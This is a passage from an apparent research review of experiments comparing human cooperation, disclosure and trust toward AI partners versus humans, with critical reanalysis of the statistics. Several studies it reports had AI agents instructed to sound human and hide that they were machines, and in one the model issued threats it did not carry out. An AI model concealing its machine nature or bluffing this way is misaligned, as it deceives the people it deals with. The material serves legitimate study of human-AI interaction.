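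When cooperation with GPT-5.2 broke down, the participant had usually defected first. This happened in 82% of cases with one chat, 95% with chat before every round and almost all cases without chat. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would forgive a known machine that broke a promise.

Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. When it could chat before every round, it often threatened to punish but did not always do so. Anwar and Georgalos report that players kept 94% to 98% of their conditional promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats. These figures combine people and GPT-5.2, and most of the statements came from the model. With chat before every round, 64% of its contributions contained a threat, compared with under 2% of participants', so the finding about threats that were not carried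 out is mostly about GPT-5.2. In the same condition, participants stated a rule of their own only 26 times, and their next choice was consistent with it 22 times. These are too few cases to show how reliably people keep promises to a machine.

### Promises to a partner you won't meet again

The experiment with 1,152 Chinese students is more useful for that question. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had each student play ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. Both players sent two messages before choosing. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the partner 10. A player who broke an agreement to cooperate that the partner kept therefore gained 10 points, while the partner lost 60.

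Half of the students, 576 people, knew what kind of partner they had. The machines were agents based on GPT-4, each with one of three personas. "Cooperative" agents were supposed to care about both players' payoffs and the partner's feelings, and "selfish" agents only about their own payoff. "Fair" agents were supposed to maximise their own payoff but also care about fairness and about the partner, though less than about themselves.

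The agents' instructions differed only in the persona. Each agent worked out what both players would earn from each combination of choices, picked an outcome to aim for and wrote a message to persuade its partner. The researchers did not tell the agents to propose cooperation or say whether they should keep an agreement. They told the agents to sound human and not to reveal that they were AI, although these students already knew.

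Cooperation was 3.8 percentage points lower with fair agents than with humans, which was not significant (p = 0.3). It was 16.9 points lower with cooperative agents and 26.5 points lower with selfish ones. These gaps correspond to Cohen's d values of 0.11, 0.52 and 0.97. Cohen's d divides a difference by the typical spread between individuals, and a d of about 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

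Ten specialists in game theory read the messages and judged whether each pair had agreed to cooperate. The last column of the table is the share of encounters that led to an agreement multiplied by the share of agreements that people kept.

| Partner | Agreed to cooperate | Person broke the agreement | Agent broke the agreement | Person agreed and kept their word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | – | 41% |
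| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 38% |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 26% |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 17% |

The gaps in the last column are nearly as large as the gaps in overall cooperation. People were less likely to keep a promise to a fair agent than to a human, but the fair agents largely made up for this by reaching more agreements. Their lead in agreements may be smaller than the table suggests, because the reported significance tests are more consistent with an agreement rate of about 80% between humans than with the reported 75.5%.

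People broke more promises to the fair agents than to each other. The agents may have talked reluctant people into promises they never meant to keep, which would explain at most part of the difference. If human pairs had also reached agreement 87.5% of the time, and people had broken every extra agreement, they would have broken about 53% in all, still less than the 57% they broke with fair agents.

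Distrust does not easily explain the results for cooperative agents. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated these agents' trustworthiness at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.5 for fair agents and −0.6 for humans. Yet the students broke two thirds of their agreements with cooperative agents, which had never broken one. This resembles the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found in games without talk. People can believe a machine's promise to cooperate without feeling that they owe it anything.

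People seem to keep their word to a machine more often when they will meet it again. In the six-round experiment in *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors*, 80% to 90% of participants cooperated when their partner proposed cooperation in the first round, and more than 75% kept their promise. Participants were less willing to make commitments to partners who did not cooperate. Over several rounds, keeping a promise can protect future cooperation as well as satisfy one's conscience, whereas in Wang and colleagues' game conscience was the only reason to keep it.

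### Do a few broken promises help?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents succeeded partly because they were imperfect. People's cooperation first rose slightly and then fell steeply as the share of promises the agents had broken to them increased. Based on the paper's coefficients, cooperation peaked when the agents had broken about 18% of their promises. On that curve, someone with a 30% chance of cooperating with agents that never break a promise would have about a 35% chance at the peak. Since nobody could make more than ten agreements, the peak corresponds to one or two broken promises per person.

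The researchers argue that fair agents resemble people, who are willing to cooperate but stop when others take advantage of them. Specialists who read the agents' reasoning judged that the fair agents broke agreements mainly to avoid risk or unequal payoffs, while the selfish ones broke them mostly to earn as much as possible.

But the researchers assigned the agents personas, not rates of broken promises. The cooperative agents never broke a promise, but they also wrote messages that students rated as clearer and more polite than the fair agents' messages. Students nevertheless rated the cooperative agents as less intelligent, and perceived intelligence predicted cooperation with agents much better than perceived trustworthiness did. People may have thought the cooperative agents were foolish from the start, or rated them as unintelligent only after taking advantage of them. The agents also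 responded to their partners' messages and the results of earlier rounds, so people's own behaviour could have affected how often agents broke promises. To test whether broken promises help, researchers would have to vary them at random and keep the messages the same. Without such a test, the curve doesn't justify building chatbots that occasionally break promises.

### How close the fair agents came to human partners

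People cooperated 3.8 points less with fair agents than with humans, a difference that is not significant, but they may still treat the two differently. The 95% confidence interval, adjusted for the study's multiple comparisons, runs from 13 points less cooperation with fair agents to 5 points more. That range includes the ten-point label effect that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues estimated for silent bots.

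Even if people had cooperated equally with the fair agents and the humans, the label could still have mattered, because no agent was labelled human and the agents' better play could have offset the label's effect. The fair agents kept 90% of their agreements, while the humans kept 55%. But the cooperative agents were even more reliable and got less cooperation, so reliability may not have helped.

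Some signs of a machine penalty remained. After the game, the researchers asked students to guess how often others in their situation had cooperated, and offered a bonus for a correct answer. Among students who guessed between 40% and 60%, those with human partners had cooperated more than those with fair agents (p = 0.03). This difference did not appear for every range of guesses.

Among the students who knew what their partners were, those with fair agents were in Xi'an, and those with humans or the other two kinds of agent were in Kunming. Differences between students in the two cities could also have hidden a machine penalty or made the fair agents look better than the cooperative ones.

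The other 576 students, who had to guess what their partners were, provide a partial check. In their half of the experiment, the groups with humans and with fair agents were both in Xi'an, and cooperation was 2 points lower with the agents. Fair agents had an advantage of only 4 points over cooperative ones (p = 0.70, not significant), compared with 13 points among students who knew what their partners were. The students paired with cooperative agents were in Taiyuan, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the persona either. Most students in this half probably suspected that their AI partners were machines, since on average they rated them as more likely to be machines than humans.

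## Claims and cues that suggest a human partner

In most of the experiments so far, participants learned what their partner was from a line in the instructions. A chatbot can also seem human because it has a name, face, voice or gender, or because nobody says what it is and people assume it is a person. People may doubt an explicit claim about what their partner is and still act on it. A robot that apologises can change how people behave even though they can see that it is a robot.

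### A research assistant called Sam

In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues tested the effect of telling people that a chatbot was human. Dolan (2025) describes the experiment in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. Twenty-two adults each talked to two chatbots, in random order, and answered questions about their health, work, social life and goals. Both chatbots followed the same script, but the researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam".

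Participants wrote longer answers to Sam and felt they had disclosed more. They also found Sam more comforting and rated it as more capable of feeling and acting. But they rated D12 slightly friendlier, and their answers to it expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative. They did not rate either chatbot as significantly more trustworthy. Whether people were more open with Sam depends on whether openness means saying more or showing more emotion.

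Most participants suspected that both partners were chatbots, and Laban told Dolan that "almost everyone knew". Laban concludes that the introduction changed people's behaviour whether or not they believed it. That would fit Nass and Moon's view that people apply social habits to computers mindlessly. But someone who suspects that Sam is a chatbot may still think there is a small chance that a person is reading, and write a little more to be polite. Participants all met both versions, so they may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

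The sample is very small, but Shechtman and Horowitz found a similar difference in length with 130 students, so the longer answers are probably not a fluke. Their cause is less clear here, because the two introductions differed in the name as well as the claim. A declared chatbot called Sam might have got some of the same benefit without a false statement. A human-like conversational style may also help. *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, which varied a chatbot's appearance and style separately, reports that a human-like style made people more willing to disclose information.

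### What 30 people can show

In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the 30 participants cooperated six or seven points more with the supposed human than with either supposed machine, although the same language model played under all three labels. The experimenter who posed as the human sat at a laptop in a second glass room during every game. Jiang and colleagues do not report asking participants whether they believed the labels.

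All 30 people played under all three labels, which gives more information than splitting them into three groups would. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the "human" and the language model runs from about 1 to 12 percentage points, so the true gap could be negligible or as large as the ten points that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues estimated. The gaps between the human label and the two machine labels have p-values of 0.026 and 0.029, but a simple correction for three comparisons raises these to about 0.08 and 0.09, above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

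The results for the 15 women show that the pattern is unstable. They cooperated most with the "rule-based" program, in about 53% of rounds, compared with about 50% with the "human" and 44% with the language model. These percentages are calculated from the published averages.

The evidence for an effect on decision times is stronger. Participants took 21% longer to choose with the "human" than with the "rule-based" program, and 14% longer than with the language model (p < 0.001 for both). The label seems to have changed how much thought people gave to the game, though its effect on their choices is uncertain.

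People cooperated almost equally with partners labeled as a "rule-based" program and as a language model, but they thought about the two differently. One participant said the rule-based program "cannot actually obtain money", and another felt nothing when it defected because it was only code. Some avoided defecting early against the language model because they thought it would remember them as untrustworthy. When asked which of the two they condemned more for a betrayal, 25 of the 30 chose the language model. An experiment that describes the partner only as "AI" could be measuring either attitude.

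### Faces that smile or look guilty

A face can suggest a human partner even when no one claims the partner is human. In the repeated game by de Melo and colleagues, people cooperated in 69% of rounds when the animated partner's expressions were cooperative, such as a smile after mutual cooperation, and in 55% when they were competitive (p = 0.020, both labels combined).

After the game, participants rated how human their partner seemed on nine scales from 1 to 7, such as "robot-like" to "human-like". Partners labeled as human averaged 4.9, and those labeled as computers averaged 4.1. The label therefore had some effect on what people believed, but many were probably unsure whether their partner was human. The partner's facial expressions had no significant effect on these ratings, although a cooperative face did increase cooperation.

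The analysis left out 42 of the 126 participants because they had not seen both the smile and the guilty look. Against this tit-for-tat program, only people who cooperated twice in a row could see both. The exclusion therefore removed the least cooperative participants, including anyone who refused to cooperate with the computer at all. De Melo and colleagues say that including everyone would give the same pattern.

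### A robot that comments on the result

In *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human*, Maggioni and Rossignoli (2021) had students in Milan play the prisoner's dilemma with either a PhD student or a humanoid robot called NAO. The students played the first round online, without knowing which kind of partner they had. Each player started with €3 and could keep it or give it up so that the partner received €6. The students then came to the laboratory, met their partner, learned the result and in most cases played a second round.

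If at least one player had defected in the first round, the partner commented in about half of the cases. The comment was an apology, a reprimand or an expression of disappointment, depending on what had happened. The table shows how many of the 305 students in the main analysis cooperated in the second round.

| Partner | No comment | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| PhD student | 56% | 74% |
| Robot | 38% | 63% |

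The robot introduced itself as a humanoid robot, so nobody could have mistaken it for a person. Its comment still raised cooperation by 25 percentage points, compared with 18 points for the PhD students' comments. The robot greeted everyone aloud, so the increase came from its comment about the game, not just from its voice.

The comment raised cooperation with robot and human partners by similar amounts, which would leave most of the gap between them in place. Maggioni and Rossignoli conclude that the comment eliminated the gap, but their data don't show this. The remaining gap of 11 points was not significant on its own. It grew to about 17 points and became significant when they adjusted for each student's first-round choice.

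The comment may have made the robot seem more human, or it may have reminded students that cooperating is the decent thing to do. Maggioni and Rossignoli say they can't separate these explanations. Comments also worked when the partner was a PhD student, which favours the reminder, since an apology can't make a person seem more human. The researchers suggest having the recorded voice that runs the game make the comment instead, which would test the reminder separately from the robot.

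Every robot in the experiment had the same human-like body, so the results do not show whether such a body helps. It may not, since people in a 1996 experiment by Kiesler, Sproull and Waters kept fewer promises to a computer that looked more human.

### Partners with a gender

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Sepideh Bazazi, Jurgis Karpus and Taha Yasseri added a gender to the human and AI labels. After two practice-like rounds without gender labels, each of the 402 British participants played with eight partners. Four were labelled human and four AI, and each group had one partner labelled female, one male, one non-binary and one who did not identify with a gender. Participants read that each bot, after learning the game, had to pick the gender it identified with. They also predicted what each partner would do.

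Participants cooperated in 50.7% of games with supposed humans and 47.8% with supposed AIs, not a significant difference. The gap is small because two larger differences partly cancel out. Participants exploited AIs more often, defecting while expecting cooperation in about 21% of games with AIs and 15% with humans. But they distrusted AIs less often, defecting while expecting defection in about 31% of games with AIs and 35% with humans.

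The partner's gender made a bigger difference than whether it was human:

| Partner's gender | Cooperated with "human" | Cooperated with "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62% | 55% |
| Male | 39% | 40% |
| Non-binary | 53% | 48% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 49% | 49% |

The researchers suggest that people cooperated with the AIs almost as much as with humans because having a gender made the AIs seem more human. If so, the gap in cooperation should have been largest for partners without a gender, but it was only half a point for those partners. But a bot that "does not identify with a gender" may also sound rather human. The researchers acknowledge that testing their idea would require comparing AIs with and without gender labels.

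Male participants cooperated with 48% of supposed humans and 43% of supposed AIs, a borderline difference (p = 0.05), while women treated the two almost equally (53% and 52%). Men also accounted for most of the gap in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. Neither result is strong, but together they justify a larger study of whether labels affect men more than women.

### Why people can like a machine and still exploit it

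A cue can increase cooperation with a machine without making people treat it like a person. To make people treat it like a person, the cue has to shrink the gap in cooperation between human and machine partners. The next table compares this gap across the three experiments, in percentage points.

| Cue | Human partner | Machine partner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive face | 55% | 54% | 1 |
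| Cooperative face | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| No comment on the result | 56% | 38% | 18 |
| Comment on the result | 74% | 63% | 11 |
| Male label | 39% | 40% | −1 |
| Female label | 62% | 55% | 7 |

Cooperation with the machine was 10 to 25 points higher with the more appealing version of each cue. The gap shrank in the robot experiment and grew in the other two. Neither the decrease nor the increases are statistically significant, so the experiments provide no good evidence that such cues narrow or widen the gap.

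The explanation may be that most cues change what people expect from a machine, but not what makes them reluctant to exploit a person. A smile after mutual cooperation suggests that the partner wants to keep cooperating, which is a good reason to cooperate in a repeated game. But it does not change who receives the machine's earnings, and in the experiments by von Schenk and colleagues, who received them strongly affected how generous people were.

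Labeling an AI as female brought a human stereotype with it but did little to protect the AI from exploitation. People cooperated with female AIs more than with any other AI, mostly because they expected cooperation in return. But among people who defected, the share who expected their partner to cooperate was higher with female AIs than with any other kind of partner.

Similarly, in conversation, participants found Chatbot D12 slightly friendlier than Sam but shared less with it. How much people like a chatbot therefore does not reliably predict whether they will treat it as they would a person.

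### When nobody says what the partner is

If a chat partner shows no face and makes no claim to be human, people have to judge from the conversation whether it is. Turing tests, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measure how well they can do this. In the standard three-party version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decides which one is the person. A judge who can't tell them apart will pick the program about half the time.

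*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments that first appeared in 2025. Judges picked the program as the human at least half the time with three AI systems. With some of these systems, judges did worse than chance, picking the program more often than the actual human. The systems had instructions that helped them pass as people.

Later work suggests the same thing. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finnish, although only 36 people completed the experiment. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 37 AI systems and 1,916 human judges. Conversation was one of six tasks, which also included describing images and associating words.

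People seem better at telling whether a partner is human when they can hear the partner. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine but only 70% of those between two people, so they often suspected a machine where there was none. This matters for automated phone calls like those of Google Duplex, though newer voice systems may be harder to recognise.

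In a three-party test, a judge who thinks both partners sound like machines still has to call one of them human, so a pass rate of 50% does not mean that half of all users would take a chatbot for a person. Two-party tests, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine, come closer to ordinary use. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier test of this kind, in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. They were right in 68% of all games but only 60% of games with bots, so they mistook the bot for a person in 40% of those games.

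These players knew that they might be talking to a machine and were trying to catch it. People who aren't looking for a machine probably notice less. In the study of romance scams, for example, nearly all participants decided that the language model was human. But most chatbots aren't instructed to pass as a person, and their usual style may give them away. Even agents that are instructed to do so can arouse suspicion, as they did among the uninformed students in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. People who see only a partner's choices in a game, as some of the raters in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues did, have even fewer cues to judge by.

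Turing tests also stop once the judge has decided, so they don't show how people would treat a partner they had mistaken for a person. If 40% of people take an undeclared bot for a person and the rest behave as though they had been told it was a bot, a label effect of ten points means that not disclosing the bot gains only four points. The benefit would be larger if people who are unsure tend to treat their partner as human, as many did in the hidden version of the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues.

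## Groups with machine members, and later dealings with people

Most of the experiments so far matched one participant with one partner. In a pair, people who defect know exactly who loses by it, and they can usually see whether the partner cooperated. Both are less clear in a group. In the public goods game from the first section, for example, if one member keeps 20 tokens, each of the other three loses only 8. If players see only the total, nobody can tell who kept tokens.

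People in groups also tend to follow the others. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) asked participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members. In groups where nobody could use AI, 73% gave more when the others gave more, and 12% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. If most people respond to what the group does, it may not matter much that one member is a machine.

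### Three supposed machines

In the 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues, 1,988 American online workers played 20 rounds in groups of four. All the players were human. In some groups, players read that their three partners were human, and in others that all three were machines, described as "computer programs that make decisions". Each player received 20 tokens per round, worth 10 cents, to keep or contribute.

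The researchers also varied what players could see and do. In the baseline version, players saw only the group's total. In the other four versions, they saw what each member had contributed, and in three of these they could respond with rewards or punishments. Either response cost the giver 4 tokens. A reward gave the recipient 12 tokens, and a punishment took 12 away. The table shows how many fewer tokens people contributed when they thought their partners were machines.

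| Version | Groups | Gap per round (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, total only | 171 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| Individual contributions visible | 82 | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Rewards | 82 | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punishments | 81 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Rewards and punishments | 81 | −1.5 to 2.3 |

The middle of the baseline range is 3.2 tokens, or 16% of what each player had to spend.

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but they did so with both supposed humans and supposed machines, so neither closed the gap. When players could choose between rewarding and punishing, the gap nearly disappeared, although the data are consistent with a gap of up to 2.3 tokens. Having both options rather than one raised contributions among supposed machines by 1.8 tokens (p = 0.025) and lowered them among supposed humans by about 1 token (p = 0.17). This narrowed the gap by 2.8 tokens, about 2.6 standard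 errors if the two estimates are independent, so the narrowing is probably real. But about a third of it may have come from people contributing less with supposed humans.

The number of rewards and punishments doesn't explain this result. Players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish. Rewards were much more common, but they became rarer under both labels when players could also punish.

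Makovi and colleagues studied how people reacted to rewards. When participants could only reward each other, people who received two or three rewards in a round from supposed humans kept contributing about as much as before. Those who received them from supposed machines contributed less in the next round, as if testing whether they could get the same rewards for less. People didn't do this when the others could also punish them. The threat of punishment may have discouraged people from testing the machines, while the rewards gave them a reason to contribute.

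The researchers stress that this explanation is exploratory, because they had not predicted the pattern and tested it only after seeing it in the data (p = 0.022). An experiment that controlled how many rewards each player received could test it properly.

With both tools available, contributions were equal, but players still rewarded supposed humans at 46% of opportunities and supposed machines at only 31%. Giving a reward is itself a way to cooperate, since the giver spends 4 tokens and the recipient gets 12. Across both labels, bonuses averaged $3.83 with both tools and $4.21 with rewards alone, so someone who cares more about people's earnings than about closing the gap might prefer to offer only rewards.

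The researchers recruited people for different conditions on different days, which is one weakness of the experiment. They treat this as equivalent to random assignment, and the participants' backgrounds were similar across conditions.

### One supposed machine among people

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Nico Mutzner, Taha Yasseri and Heiko Rauhut put three people in a group with one program, which they labelled either human or AI. The program always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. In each of ten rounds, each player had 100 tokens and saw only the group's total. The final sample was 236 people.

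Average contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 under both labels. The researchers estimate that people contributed 0.4 tokens less when the program was labelled AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. They conclude that they can rule out label effects larger than about 4 tokens in 100. The result also passed an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, using a limit of 5 tokens that the researchers had not chosen in advance.

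After the experiment, 44 participants (18.6%) said they had doubted the description of their group. Excluding them from the analysis did not make the label effect significant, though the estimated disadvantage of the AI label grew by about 2 tokens.

The limit of 4 tokens is probably too strict. The statistical model accounts for repeated decisions by the same person but not for group membership. The 236 people played in about 80 groups, and members of a group reacted to one another's contributions. If the correlation within groups was 0.2, for example, the standard error should be about 18% larger. This correction alone would not overturn the equivalence result.

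A larger problem is that the model controls for what the participant and the other members contributed in the previous round. If the AI label lowered contributions from the start, controlling for those earlier contributions would hide part of its effect. In the model, each extra token a participant gave in one round predicts 0.28 more tokens in the next, and each extra token in the others' average predicts 0.14 more. An effect that built up over several rounds could therefore be about 1.6 times the reported one, and the experiment would rule out only effects larger than about 6 tokens.

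Hiding individual contributions also weakened the test. A program that gives 100 tokens instead of none raises the average contribution of a participant's three partners by 33 tokens, but according to the model this raises the participant's next contribution by less than 5. If people respond so weakly to a real difference in contributions, it is not surprising that a label had no visible effect.

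### Why the two results may agree

The two experiments differ in how many partners people thought were machines, and this may be enough to explain their results. The baseline version of Makovi and colleagues' experiment also included groups in which people thought only one or two of their partners were machines. Cooperation in these groups was no different from that in all-human groups. The comparison was exploratory, but it fits the result with a single supposed AI.

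The effect might also grow in proportion to the number of machines. If three supposed machines lower contributions by 16% of the endowment, one would lower them by about 5%, or 5 tokens in 100. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut could easily have missed an effect of that size. The exploratory groups are evidence against this idea, since two supposed machines should have produced a gap of about 2 tokens in 20. However, the paper gives no confidence interval for that comparison.

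Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut suggest that a human majority protects cooperation. But in a group of four with two supposed machines, only half the members are human, so a majority may not be necessary, and perhaps one other person is enough. Someone who keeps their tokens in a group with three machines may think that nobody else loses money, whereas with even one human partner they are taking money from a person. This would fit von Schenk and colleagues' finding that people are much more generous to a machine when a person receives its earnings. Researchers could test this explanation by telling people in groups with three supposed machines that other participants will receive what the machines earn.

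### Neighbours and crowds

Two other group experiments found little effect of labelling bots, but they also gave people less opportunity to exploit the bots. Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023) arranged five players in a chain in *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*. Each player received 30 units per round, which they could give to their neighbours but not keep, so they earned only what their neighbours gave them. In most sessions a program secretly took one of the places. Some programs gave more to neighbours who had given them more, and others gave nothing.

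In a separate experiment with 128 people in 32 networks, the researchers labeled the program's place "bot". With a bot that reciprocated, people earned 248 units on average when they could see the label and 228 when they couldn't (p = 0.36). With a stingy bot, they earned 209 with the label and 205 without it (p = 0.77). Satisfaction hardly changed either. In the main experiment, a stingy bot in the middle of the chain had made people more satisfied with the game, apparently because it led them to trade more evenly with one another.

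These averages don't rule out a sizeable effect of the label. With the reciprocating bot, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20 units less with the label to 60 units more. The averages also don't show how people treated the bot itself, because any units they withheld from it could go to a human neighbour instead and raise human earnings. Players couldn't keep any units, so they had no selfish reason to hold back.

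*Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* tested whether people follow a crowd of machines. Each of 1,997 UK residents played 11 rounds against 20 scripted opponents, called either "Bots" or "Players". The payoffs resembled those in the game of chicken. Cooperating earned 6 points against a cooperator and 4 against a defector, while defecting earned 10 and 0 respectively, so the less popular choice was always the better one. The share of opponents who cooperated rose steadily from 10% to 90% over the game.

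Many people followed the majority even when it earned them fewer points. When 90% of the opponents cooperated, cooperating earned an average of 5.8 points and defecting earned 9, but 52% of participants still cooperated. The researchers classified 30% of participants as following the majority, and the share was similar whether the opponents were called bots or players. Overall cooperation differed by only about 1 percentage point between the two labels.

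The participants who read "Bots" had noticed the word. They were more likely than those who read "Player" to think that their opponents chose at random or used some other strategy, yet they made the same choices. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of ten points, the size of the label effect that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues estimated in pairs. But some people who read only "Player" may have guessed they were facing bots, and nobody could single out one opponent to repay or exploit.

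### What the group seems to expect

AI can affect a group even when all its members are human. Atella-Suri and Kube told some participants that nobody in their group was allowed to use AI, and told others that some members of their group might be allowed to use it but the participants themselves were not. Average contributions in a one-shot public goods game were 9.5 out of 20 tokens in the first case and 7.4 in the second. The difference is significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), but a two-tailed test based on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.07.

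Participants' expectations of what the others would contribute hardly changed (7.8 and 7.3 tokens), but the amount they thought the others would consider appropriate fell from 8.6 tokens to 6.6 (p < 0.001). They also felt less close to members who might use AI. The possibility of AI advice may therefore have weakened the sense of obligation to the group more than it changed predictions of what others would contribute.

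Another possible explanation is that these participants contributed less because the rule seemed unfair. They had learned that others might use a tool that they themselves were forbidden to use. An experiment in which other members could consult a friend instead of an AI would help separate the two explanations.

It would have been reasonable to worry that chatbots would give selfish advice. When the researchers put the same decision to ChatGPT 5.3 Instant 100 times, it recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and everything 54 times.

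Participants in this game chose only once, before seeing any contributions, so they knew little about the group beyond its description. In the ten-round experiment with one supposed AI, people could respond to the group's actual contributions, which may be why the label mattered less there.

Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, studied social expectations more directly. Their five studies, with 7,917 people in all, used a small artificial society with four roles:

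- A helper decides whether to split some money equally with a beneficiary, who has none.
- A punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of the helper's if the helper refuses.
- A trustor sees what the helper or the punisher did and decides how much money to send to that player, as in the investment game.

The trustor was always human, but bots could fill the other roles. When the beneficiary was human, 86% of helpers shared, compared with 59% when it was a bot. Helpers also had less to gain by sharing with a bot, as the next table shows.

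| | Human beneficiary | Bot beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Trustor's money sent to a helper who shared | 68% | 63% |
| Trustor's money sent to a helper who refused | 14% | 27% |
| Punishers who punished a refusal | 48% | 27% |

Sharing with a human raised the amount trustors sent by 54 percentage points, while sharing with a bot raised it by only 36. The difference arose mostly because trustors were more lenient towards people who had refused to share with a bot. Punishers were also more lenient towards these people, and had little to gain from punishing them. Punishing someone who had refused to share with a human raised trust in the punisher by 21 points, compared with 5 points if the person had refused to share with a bot.

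People may hold back from exploiting another person partly because third parties would trust them less, and they have less to fear when the victim is a bot. Experiments with isolated pairs can't show this reason for treating machines worse. Helpers also mentioned moral or other principles less often when explaining their decisions about bot beneficiaries (21%) than about human ones (47%).

In a further study, people who thought others agreed about the duty to share also placed more trust in helpers who shared. The researchers then told trustors that most people thought helpers should share. In one experiment, which brought back earlier participants after about a year, this message raised the trust bots gained by sharing with humans from 44 points to 55. In another, which randomly assigned new and returning participants, it raised the trust people gained by sharing with bots from 37 points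 to 46.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because neither experiment reproduced the other's significant result. The analyses also left out people who did not believe the message, so the second experiment compared believers with a group that had received no message and from which no sceptics had been removed. The believers may have differed from that group to begin with.

### Playing with people afterwards

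If playing with machines makes people more selfish, they might also be more selfish in later dealings with people. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports two preregistered experiments with 4,171 American adults. Participants first played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner labelled either human or bot. They then played ten more rounds with another participant.

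People who had played with a supposed bot cooperated less with the person who came next. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times those of people who had played with a supposed human, and in the second they were 0.74 times as high. If someone would otherwise have had a 50% chance of cooperating, that chance would fall to about 32% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. These estimates account for how participants had played in the first game, so they don't simply reflect people continuing to play as before.

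The first experiment probably overstates the effect, so the second experiment's smaller estimate is the better one. The first experiment matched people whose first partners had been of the same kind, so two people who had both played with a bot could discourage each other. People who had played with a bot were also more likely to doubt that their new partner was real. The second experiment matched people without regard to their first partner, and the doubts no longer differed significantly between the labels.

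The first partner's strategy also affected later cooperation, and there was no clear sign that this effect depended on the label. In the first experiment, the odds that people cooperated at the start of the second game were about three times as high after a tit-for-tat partner as after a random one. In the second experiment, they were almost twice as high, but this benefit faded about halfway through the game. Before then, it outweighed the label's effect. People who had played with a known tit-for-tat bot had about 1.4 times the odds of cooperating (1.93 × 0.74) of people who had played with a supposed human who chose at random.

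The researchers suspected that people feel less empathy for a bot and carry this over to the next partner. In the second experiment, participants rated their empathy for the first partner before playing, and those who expected a bot gave lower ratings. Taking these ratings into account reduced the later effect of the label by about a third. But the researchers measured empathy but did not vary it, so something else could have lowered both empathy and cooperation, such as people taking a game with a bot less seriously.

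Nobody played the second game without first playing with a partner, so the experiments can't show whether playing with a bot makes people less cooperative or playing with a supposed human makes them more so. Adding bots to people's lives would reduce cooperation between humans only in the first case. If people who play with bots are just missing a chance to practise cooperating, the harm would depend on whether the bot replaces a human partner.

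The same paper describes earlier experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm divide money unfairly became less willing to punish an unfair person. Those experiments had no fair algorithm for comparison, so either the unfairness or the machine itself could have caused the change. AI can also change how people treat one another while it is still present. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, report that AI affected human team members' shared language and how close-knit they were.

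A single machine in a group of people may not have a lasting effect on cooperation. After the ten-round public goods game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, participants played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with someone they were told was another member of their group. They cooperated about as often whether the group had included a supposed AI or only supposed humans. However, they had never dealt with the AI alone, since two real people played alongside them throughout the group game.

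## Customers, negotiators and teammates

A customer who hears a loan offer by phone, or a worker who writes an advertisement with a partner, is not in a social dilemma. The customer has little to gain by cheating the caller, and the worker wants the partner to do well. People's willingness to exploit machines, which explained much of the label effect in the games, should therefore matter less. Doubts about skill should matter more, because even a cooperative partner is of little use if it writes badly. People also bring habits from ordinary life to these situations, such as hanging up on unwanted callers.

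A label can affect whether people begin or continue an interaction, how much effort and information they put into it, and how good the result is. It can affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, people may hang up on a machine more often but be no less likely to accept its offers.

### A loan offer by phone

*Machines vs. Humans*, by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), reports the best-known field experiment on disclosure. More than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received a scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker, chosen at random. According to Leeuwis's summary, *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, they were borrowers with good credit who had repaid 11 of 12 monthly instalments. The caller invited them to renew the loan and mentioned a special offer that expired in 24 hours. The chatbot had a female voice, and 97% of customers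 did not notice that it was a machine.

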